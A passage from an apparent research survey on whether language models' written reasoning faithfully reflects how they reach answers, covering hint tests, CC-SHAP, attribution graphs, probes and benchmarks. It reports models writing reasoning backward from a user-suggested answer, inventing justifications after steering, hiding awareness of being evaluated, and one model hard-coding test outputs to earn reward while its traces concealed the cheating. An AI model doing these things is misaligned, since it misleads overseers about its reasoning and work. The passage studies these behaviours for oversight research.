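GPT-4o almost always answered that nobody could tell, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man asking for help. They suggest that safety training had taught it to avoid judgements involving social groups. An ordinary hint test would not have checked for this influence, because no one had planted it.

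On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The 90% intervals overlap heavily, so these rankings are uncertain. Results on individual questions are often more useful than the overall scores. For example, on one medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations.

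This design collects 50 responses per version, so it can separate a concept's effect from ordinary variation better than Bolla and colleagues' deletion test, which compared single answers. The design still requires enough influential concepts to compare. On the bake-sale question, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answers. A correlation can't be calculated from three identical values, so Claude's score of 0.45 must come largely from the statistical model, which uses data from other questions.

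Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features, first without seeing its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

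normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions of the pharmacist's model are right 70% of the time without its explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10/0.30 = 0.33. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models' gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the best model's explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These explanations were written for users, but traces led to the same overall conclusion.

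An explanation could help even if it didn't reflect the model's own reasoning, by stating criteria that most models use. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Models with no access to the original computation could therefore provide roughly nine-tenths of that gain. The remaining difference is modest but real evidence that models' explanations contain some information specific to their own decisions.

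Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because stronger models follow planted hints less often. That may be true of the best proprietary models, but in 2026 Young's hints still changed roughly three in ten answers from open-weight models.

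### Consistency across different prompts

Predicting answers to changed questions also requires consistency, but of a different kind from agreement between repeated runs. *Position*, the 2026 paper that argues for training models to be self-consistent, provides a way to compare the two. It scores pairs of inputs and outputs with a function φ and proposes training models to make its average large:

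E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

Here x₁ and x₂ are related prompts, y₁ and y₂ are the model's outputs, and φ is 0 if the outputs have the required relationship and −1 if they don't. Agreement on one prompt is the special case where x₁ and x₂ are identical and the outputs must match. The model that always gives the kidney argument and answers B gets a perfect score of 0.

When the prompt changes, whether the answer should change too depends on what was changed. If the pharmacist removes the doctor's remark, the answer should stay the same, because the trace contained only medical reasons. If she changes the kidney results to normal, the answer should switch to A, because poor results were the trace's reason for ruling A out. A model that answers B every time fails the second test, even though its answers are consistent.

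Repeated sampling still helps to interpret failures, because a model whose answers vary at random can't be predicted perfectly even from a faithful explanation. Mayne and colleagues sampled two models repeatedly and calculated the best possible score, which comes from always predicting the most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, the limit was 77.8% and the gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

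*Position* acknowledges that a model trained on φ could satisfy the function in useless ways, such as by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and suggests also rewarding helpfulness. A model could also learn to write explanations too vague to imply anything about other cases. If developers adopt such training, evaluators will need to test with kinds of changes that the training didn't include.

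## Comparing the trace with the model's internal activity

Most of the tests so far change a prompt or a trace and record what the model writes next. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. Self-consistency is whether a model's outputs fit together when its inputs change. A model could pass every test even if one mechanism produced its answers and a separate one produced matching explanations. Passing is also provisional, because another edit might expose a mismatch.

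### What CC-SHAP measures

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on 11 open models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. Results varied widely between tests. For a small Llama 2 model on one set of questions, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%. GPT-2's traces all passed two of the tests and all failed three others. GPT-2's answers did not change when the tests made their edits, which some tests count as a pass and others as a failure.

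Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the prompt influences the answer with how much it influences the explanation. It uses Shapley values. A token's Shapley value, φ_j, is the average change in the probability of an output when that token joins different subsets of the other tokens. Dividing by the total gives each token's share of the influence:

r_j = φ_j / Σ_i |φ_i|

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the shares for the answer and the average shares for the words of the explanation. Here is an invented example for the pharmacist's model:

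| Part of the prompt | Share for the answer | Share for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney results | 0.125 | 0.750 |
| Severity of the infection | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Senior doctor's remark | 0.750 | 0.125 |

The score is 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match. It is low because the answer depends on the remark, while the explanation depends on the kidney results.

Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP brings evaluators closer to a model's inner workings, but they still classify it as a measure of self-consistency. That classification seems right, since CC-SHAP works by masking parts of the prompt and recording output probabilities. A high score also can't establish that the answer depended on the trace. A model that picks B because of the kidney results, and separately writes an argument about them, could score 1 even if the argument had no effect on its answer. On a commonsense task, GPT-2's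 traces had the highest CC-SHAP score of all 11 models, 0.35, although cutting the traces short, adding mistakes to them or replacing them with filler never changed its answer.

CC-SHAP scores varied very little when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the test three times with seven of the models. They explain that the input shares stay almost the same even when the model writes a different explanation. The score may therefore not reflect important differences between explanations, such as when the model cites the kidney results in one run and a drug interaction in the next.

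### Which claims need evidence about the process

Behavioural tests can be defended well against part of this criticism. Editing the trace directly tests whether the answer depends on it, whatever the mechanism, and deleting the doctor's remark from the prompt shows whether there was an influence to disclose. The tests measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't show that they all fail. Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations can help predict a model's answers to new cases, which is useful even if nobody knows how the model produced those answers.

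Correspondence, by contrast, is a claim about steps inside the model. Psychologists call the evidence that such claims need "evidence based on response processes", and the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* include it among the kinds of evidence for validity. If a test is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, its developers should find out whether people reason about the problems or just apply a memorized procedure. They might ask people how they solved a problem, time their responses or track their eye movements.

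Asking a language model how it solved a problem only produces another explanation that may not be faithful. Evaluators with access to the model's parameters can instead record and alter its internal activity. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends using such interventions to check traces. The pharmacist needs them if she wants to claim that the model worked through the steps it wrote, but not if she only wants to know whether the remark influenced the answer.

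### Tracing computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined such steps in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's processing using 30 million features, many of which represent recognizable concepts. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which arrows show how active features influence each other and the output. They removed weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

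The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed or activated features in the original and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted. In one case, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although it had written no reasoning.

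Their best-known case is the sum 36 + 59. The graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates that the total is near 92, and the other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

The last-digit path partly matches this description, but Lindsey and colleagues found nothing corresponding to carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and that its own method of adding developed separately during training. If so, it could give the same textbook explanation every time without ever adding that way.

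The case shows that an explanation the model gave after answering did not match its internal activity. It doesn't show that the model would ignore a written calculation. If Claude wrote "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could use that text when generating later tokens, and the answer might depend on it.

In another case, the model did write its reasoning before the answer. It was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. According to the graph, the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as if it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved its output away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model consistently wrote reasoning that led to the new one.

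The trace presents 4 as calculated from 0.8, but the model worked backward from 4 to get 0.8. Changing the hint would have shown that it mattered, without any access to the model's internals. The graph also shows how the hint entered the calculation, but the method doesn't trace why the model attended to it.

In a comparison case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it computing the square root of 64, and the model still reached the right answer when the suggested answer changed. So the same model can write some steps that match its computation and others that don't. In another trace, the model claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation but couldn't rule one out because their graphs are incomplete.

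A medical example is closer to the pharmacist's problem. The model was asked which other symptom to check for in a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests. It answered "visual disturbances" and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before the model wrote the word, and suppressing them changed the answer to decreased appetite, a symptom of another possible diagnosis. So the stated diagnosis corresponded to a step in the model's processing. In another case, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the graph didn't show whether the model had really compared the diagnoses.

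### Reading an answer before the trace states it

Probes take less work than drawing and interpreting a graph for every trace. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as the model's eventual answer, from the model's internal activity. If a probe can predict B before the trace gives any reasons, the model may already have settled on B.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. As each trace progressed, they compared the probes' predictions with the answer the model gave when they interrupted it. They also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identify any answer reached in the text so far.

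On MMLU exam questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the interrupted model were accurate long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues calculated the average difference in how fast the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

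In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These traces contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, realizations and changes of direction per step as the others, so such passages seem to partly reflect real uncertainty. But attempts to match individual passages with shifts in the probe's confidence gave inconsistent results.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model continues to deliberate in text after becoming confident internally. Such reasoning mainly fails to disclose the model's confidence, because that early confidence could still rest on the reasons the model later writes down.

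Several studies have also tried changing the early signal. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that simple probes could predict the model's answer before the trace began, and that steering the model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity, changed the answer. Some of the resulting traces contained invented facts that supported the new answer, while others ended with that answer even though their steps didn't support it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), summarizing one such experiment, reports that the answer could be predicted with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks and that steering flipped it in over half of cases.

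In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found similar early signals for whether a model would call an external tool. Steering flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. After a flip, the model often justified the new decision in its trace instead of resisting it.

Other decisions seem to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can choose not to act, probed a model at four points in its reasoning. For the first three-quarters of the trace, the probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as the 0.631 from the text alone. It reached 0.976 only at the end. That final figure is hard to interpret, because by then the model's activity may contain information copied from what it has just written.

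### Why a readable answer may not be a decision

A probe is especially likely to be able to predict a model's answers early if the model is consistent. Before the trace starts, every run of a prompt has the same internal activity, apart from rounding differences, so a probe must make the same prediction each time. It can't be right more often than the model gives its most common answer. If the model picks B in 80% of runs, the probe's accuracy on that prompt can't exceed 80%, but the limit rises to 100% if the model always picks B.

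This limit applies to both the trace-driven and prompt-driven models. A probe trained on many patients could learn that poor kidney results usually lead to B, and predict the trace-driven model's answer before the model has written the argument that determines it. An early prediction is more informative on a problem that takes several difficult steps, because a small probe is unlikely to solve it on its own. Evaluators should at least check how well a classifier predicts the answer from the question alone, as *Why2Speak* did.

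Steering shows that the signal has an effect, but it doesn't show that the model had already decided. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* concludes that its probes probably detect task-relevant concepts that together determine the answer, rather than a dedicated signal for the answer. Strengthening the concept of kidney damage could make the model write an argument about kidney damage and then choose B because of that argument. To test this, an evaluator could paste the steered trace into a run without steering. If the model still chose B, the influence could have passed through the text.

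A probe may also detect a word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles that have several possible answers. They took the moment just before the model first mentioned a wrong option, using only traces that hadn't yet mentioned the right one and that later reached it. At that point they trained one probe to predict the next option mentioned and another to predict the final answer:

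| Model | Next option mentioned (guessing rate) | Final answer (guessing rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

The probe predicted the Qwen model's final answer with an accuracy of 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and 0.857 one token before. A successful answer probe could therefore be detecting little more than the next word.

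Han and colleagues then replaced the Qwen model's activity just before it mentioned one option with its activity before it mentioned another. The option it mentioned next changed to match in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without replacement. This experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that an option can be readable from the model's activity and control the next few words while hardly affecting the conclusion.

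The pattern did not hold for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the probes predicted the final answer much better than the next option. They beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by 23 for the next option. The advantage for the final answer was already 40 points before the trace had mentioned any option. Han and colleagues can't say why the results differ, because they also changed the task, the type of probe and the positions they tested.

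A probe's failure to find an answer is just as ambiguous. In Boppana and colleagues' study, simple linear probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance, while probes that combined activity across the trace succeeded. When Han and colleagues tried to repeat their puzzle experiment with the second kind of probe, some didn't train properly. The researchers rightly don't treat this as evidence that the information was missing.

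Successful results also need controls. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show social emotions in a dead salmon. If a probe predicts the pharmacist's answers as well from an untrained network as from the trained one, it is probably picking up information in the prompt rather than a decision.

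### Turning internal evidence into a score

Few researchers have tried to turn evidence about internal features into a general test of traces. Chen, Plaat and van Stein took features that were active when two small Pythia models solved GSM8K problems with a trace, and inserted some of them into runs without a trace. This made the answer more probable in the model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million. So the larger model's traces seem to be associated with internal activity that helps produce the answer, but the experiment doesn't check whether each written step has an internal counterpart.

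Scoring correspondence would require checking the trace's steps against the model's internal activity. For each step, an evaluator could look for a counterpart in that activity, suppress it and see whether later steps change as the trace implies. Suppose she examines 20 steps, confirms 6, finds that 2 contradict the internal computation and can't determine the other 12. The share of steps that correspond could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Leaving out the undetermined steps would give 75%, but that figure would be misleading if the tools work best on simple steps.

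Undetermined steps are probably common. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful graphs capture only a small part of the model's processing. They chose cases that worked, so their examples show that faithful and unfaithful steps exist, but not how common either is. They also had a good idea of what to look for, which an evaluator checking an ordinary trace may not have.

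In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult to produce. Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from that long-term goal to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

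Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the outlook for tracing mechanisms is much better than he had feared. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, evaluators may be able to study the original network directly instead of an imperfect imitation of it, but they will still have to work out how its neurons combine to produce a particular answer.

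Anthropic has had more success translating internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe another's activity in words and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 apparently believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

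According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, though the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than faithful description, so these texts also need independent checks. If the pharmacist read in one of them that the doctor's remark had led her model to choose B, she would still have to delete the remark and run the model again to check.

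## Checking faithfulness measures on cases with known answers

To check a faithfulness measure, an evaluator needs traces that she already knows are faithful or unfaithful. She can then see how often the measure gives the faithful ones a better score.

To find traces whose faithfulness is known, researchers have edited what a model knows, asked people to label traces, and trained versions of a model that differ in how openly they use hints. Some of these methods give more trustworthy labels than others, and a measure that does well on one set of traces may fail on another.

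### Two versions of a model with different reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose one version of the pharmacist's model learns that antibiotic A would harm this patient's kidneys, and the other learns that A interacts with the patient's blood thinner. Both pick B. The kidney explanation is then faithful only to the first version, and the blood thinner explanation only to the second.

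In one of their own examples, the question is whether Rihanna is a singer. One version learns that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both answer no. For the first version, a good measure should give the explanation that she is a researcher a higher score than the explanation that she is a lawyer. Causal diagnosticity is how often this happens:

causal diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

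Besides checking facts, the models completed analogies about cities and countries, counted objects, and answered questions that required several facts. For example, a model that learns that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture still counts two fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit.

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new facts in the prompt and left the models' parameters unchanged. They also supplied the explanations, because a model's own explanation might not mention the edited fact.

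They tested seven measures. Four are Lanham and colleagues' ways of changing a trace. CC-SHAP compares how the parts of the prompt influence the answer and the explanation. Simulatability is whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer. The counterfactual edits test inserts a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second:

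| Measure | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP on traces | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
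| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

A measure that assigned random scores on a continuous scale would get about 0.50. No measure did significantly better than that in every test. Paraphrasing came closest. It scored above 0.50 in all eight tests, and significantly above it in five. Two of the other three tests used the questions that required several facts. There were only 200 of these questions, so a score had to reach about 0.57 to be significant. But even paraphrasing's best score in the table, 0.61, means it failed on about four pairs in ten.

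The performance of the other measures depended heavily on the model. On fact checking, the filler-token measure ranked 82% of pairs correctly with Qwen but only 28% with Gemma. Larger models didn't reliably help. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paraphrasing measure reached 0.94 on counting but only 0.40 on analogies.

### Ties, failed edits and repeated facts

The formula counts a tie as a failure, which seriously disadvantages measures that can only return "faithful" or "unfaithful". If a coin toss decided each verdict, the two explanations in a pair would tie half the time and the faithful one would win a quarter of the time, so guessing would score 0.25, not 0.50. A measure that labelled every explanation faithful would score 0, the same as one that ranked every pair the wrong way round.

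Adding a random word seldom changes a model's answer, so nearly all explanations probably pass the counterfactual edit test and the pairs tie. The zeros on this test therefore don't show that it is worse than guessing.

Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no versions of the trace-editing tests with continuous versions, which record how much the answer's probability changes. For early answering on fact checking, switching to the continuous version raised Qwen's score from 0.03 to 0.75. They conclude that continuous measures are more diagnostic, which may be true, but breaking ties at random would also raise the score. Giving half a point for each tie, as AUROC does, would separate the effect of breaking ties from any real diagnostic improvement.

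Some of the edits also failed. After a successful edit, the model should assign a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did so on fact checking, but less than half the time on analogies, probably because the new facts about capitals conflicted with well-known ones. The analogy labels are therefore unreliable, which undermines the highest score in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.94. Without the analogies, paraphrasing is significantly better than guessing in four of six tests.

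Putting the new fact in the prompt also means that one explanation repeats what the model has just read while the other contradicts it, so a measure could succeed by detecting the repetition. To see whether the editing method mattered, Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's parameters instead. On fact checking, the filler tokens measure's score fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and early answering's fell from 0.75 to 0.48.

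They nevertheless report a correlation of 0.91 between the measures' scores under the two editing methods on this task, and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. The correlation is high only because simulatability and counterfactual edits score almost zero under both methods, and it falls to −0.37 when those two measures are excluded.

The labels also fit some definitions of faithfulness better than others. In the tests on traces, the model reads the supplied explanation before it answers. Suppose the version that knows about the kidneys reads the explanation about the blood thinner and picks B because of it. By the study's definition, the explanation is unfaithful, since it doesn't match what this version had learned. But the answer depends on the explanation, so a test of dependence should give it a high score. A poor result on these labels is therefore stronger evidence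 against a measure of whether explanations match a model's knowledge than against a measure of dependence.

### Labels from human readers

*FaithCoT-Bench* uses traces that models wrote themselves. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled more than 1,000 traces from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions covered logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine.

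The experts first worked separately, then discussed disagreements and uncertain cases, and finally checked each other's labels. They discarded any trace they still disagreed on. Their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was between 0.81 and 0.97. This overstates how well two new readers would agree, because it was measured after the discussions. A high kappa is evidence that the labeling was consistent, but the experts could still have agreed on wrong labels.

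*FaithCoT-Bench* acknowledges that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so the experts relied on visible signs. The most common were skipped steps and reasoning that focused on the chosen option while neglecting the others.

One question asked what "coma" originally stood for. In its trace, the model explained that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, and correctly concluded that it didn't stand for anything. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful because the model seemed to overturn its earlier reasoning without explanation. The last steps are clumsy, but they don't show how the model chose its answer. For another trace, the recorded reason is only "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

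Such readers could miss the problem in the pharmacist's earlier case. Her model picked B because of the senior doctor's remark and then wrote a complete, orderly argument about the kidneys. They would probably label that trace "faithful" because it has no visible fault. They could also make the opposite mistake with a trace that skips a step, which may be accurate if the model also skipped that step internally.

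This is Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can only rate plausibility. The labels could still be useful if the visible signs usually accompany real unfaithfulness, but *FaithCoT-Bench* leaves that question to future work.

Methods that examine internal activity have the same problem when tested on these labels. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) build one graph from the model's internal computation and another from the written sentences, and treat a large difference between them as a sign of unfaithfulness. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on how internal activity develops through the layers and over the course of the trace. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful traces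 and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, was about 0.74 across five datasets, four of them from *FaithCoT-Bench*. On those four, the classifier learned to predict the experts' verdicts, so it may have found real differences in the computation or only internal signs of the faults the experts noticed in the text.

### The eleven detectors

None of the benchmark's eleven detectors measures sampling consistency, and neither do those that Wang and colleagues compare with their own.

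The nearest equivalent to repeated sampling in *FaithCoT-Bench* is option shuffling, which reorders the answer options and checks whether the answer stays the same. Over the 16 combinations of model and question set, its kappa with the experts' labels averages only 0.04, where 0 means chance-level agreement. This is weak evidence about repeated sampling, because reordering the options adds variation that identical prompts don't have. The benchmark also generally treats an unchanged answer after a perturbation as a possible sign of unfaithfulness, which is a doubtful rule here because a good answer shouldn't change just because the options move.

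The benchmark's two language-model judges did best. The one that assessed whole traces had a kappa between 0.30 and 0.67 on logic and algebra. But a judge and a human reader are given the same text and may be misled by the same things, which would inflate their agreement.

### Correct and incorrect answers

In their 2026 re-analysis of the benchmark, Angdembay and colleagues found that much of what the detectors pick up is whether the answer is correct. Their judge was GPT-4o-mini, which read the question and the trace but not the correct answer. Step removal is the average change in the answer's probability when one step is deleted. These are the AUROCs:

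| Signal | All traces | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is incorrect | 0.696 | – | – |
| Language-model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |

The judge's figures cover all 1,303 labelled traces, and the others cover 633 traces with complete data.

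A simple calculation shows why incorrectness does so well. Of the 340 traces labelled unfaithful, 233 (69%) had incorrect answers, compared with 281 of the 963 labelled faithful (29%). For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these rates:

0.5 + (0.685 − 0.292)/2 = 0.70

Flagging a trace as unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong requires knowing the right answer, so it isn't a usable detector. But its score of 0.70 on these traces shows how well a measure can do without detecting unfaithfulness at all. Agreement between samples would get the same score if it predicted correctness perfectly.

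Each column covers only correct or only incorrect answers, so a measure can't score better by predicting correctness. On incorrect answers, Angdembay and colleagues found no metric-based signal detectably above chance. Modest effects remain possible, since the 95% interval for step removal, scored in the reverse direction, extends to 0.598. The judge did better than chance on incorrect answers, but was much less accurate than on correct ones.

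On correct answers, counting unsupported steps seems to work mostly because it measures length. Longer traces have more steps and therefore more unsupported ones. The share of steps that are unsupported, which adjusts for length, had an AUROC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

Step removal did worst on correct answers, which fits the earlier explanation that models can rederive a missing step. But the reversal may not be general. When Wang and colleagues tested a related score, answer tracing, using Qwen3 on the same four question sets, answer tracing had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.74.

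The 69% figure is uncertain too. The experts probably knew which answers were correct, and this may have influenced their labels. The benchmark's original paper also gives different counts, with 204 of 389 unfaithful traces (52%) having incorrect answers. On those counts, incorrectness would have an AUROC of only 0.64. Between the two versions, the number of traces labelled unfaithful despite a correct answer fell from 185 to 107, although the total number of traces grew, so some of these traces must have changed label or dropped out.

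Angdembay and colleagues also found that the documentation for the released data reversed the label codes for correct and incorrect answers. Anyone who relied on the documentation before the maintainers corrected it in July 2026 would have swapped the two groups.

### Ranking whole models

Another way to check a measure is to see whether it ranks models correctly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports such a test on graduate-level science questions with added hints, using only cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. By their judgments, 89.4% of traces did for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, so an accurate measure should give Qwen the better scores.

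It did on three measures. One is how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading only the trace. The other two use gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token. They measure how much of this sensitivity is to the prompt and how much is to the trace.

A fourth measure, KL-Nec, ranked the two models the wrong way round. It compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the trace:

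KL-Nec = KL(p(answer | prompt, trace) ‖ p(answer | prompt))

A large KL-Nec value should mean that the answer needs the trace, but the value was smaller for Qwen. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* concludes that KL-Nec is unreliable on its own as a measure of faithfulness.

This is a reasonable warning, but the test isn't decisive. The judges assessed whether the trace disclosed the hint, while KL-Nec is supposed to measure how much the answer depends on the trace. Blocking the trace leaves the hint in the prompt, so a model that openly follows the hint could give the same answer without its trace. It would then have a low KL-Nec despite its honest disclosure.

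The successes are no more decisive, because with only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness still has an even chance of ranking them correctly. Asking each model more questions doesn't change this. It only makes it clearer that the models differ. The two gradient measures are also shares of the same total, so their successes aren't independent.

Training several versions of one model gives a better comparison, because the versions share the same starting point. In one experiment, Gemma 3 4B learned to repair faulty code and earned a reward when the code passed visible tests. It also learned to cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs. After ordinary training, its traces almost never revealed the cheating. Four other versions were trained with methods meant to make the answer rely more on the trace, and the traces of three of them revealed the cheating much more often.

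The gradient measure of reliance on the prompt was lower for those three versions than for the other two. An unrelated measure would rank the same three lowest only one time in ten. But the training methods limit how much the model learns to go directly from prompt to answer, which is close to what the measure records, so they might improve the score even if the traces became no more faithful.

A separate arithmetic experiment partly addresses this concern. The researchers changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects on the answer. With ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With three of the four modified methods, changing the trace had about as much effect as changing the prompt, or more. This is direct evidence that the training method affected what the answer depended on, without relying on gradients or a judge's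 reading of the trace.

### When constructed cases do not carry over

Traces that researchers make unfaithful on purpose may differ from those that occur in ordinary use. To test this, Angdembay and colleagues gave a model the right answer to a mathematics problem and told it to write convincing reasoning that led to that answer. They also collected traces where the same model had solved the problem itself, then tested whether probes could tell the two kinds of trace apart.

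The probes did better than chance in all seven models tested, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.81 on held-out traces. The next step was to apply them to the human-labelled traces from *FaithCoT-Bench*.

They also built a more natural set using hints. When a model got a problem wrong, they asked again and added "I think the answer is", followed by the right answer and an expression of doubt. They kept traces that switched to this answer without mentioning the hint. The table shows how well probes trained on each set separated faithful from unfaithful human-labelled traces, as the average AUROC over the model's layers:

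| Model and training traces | Incorrect answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hinted | 0.616 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructed | – | 0.517 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hinted | 0.484 | 0.425 |

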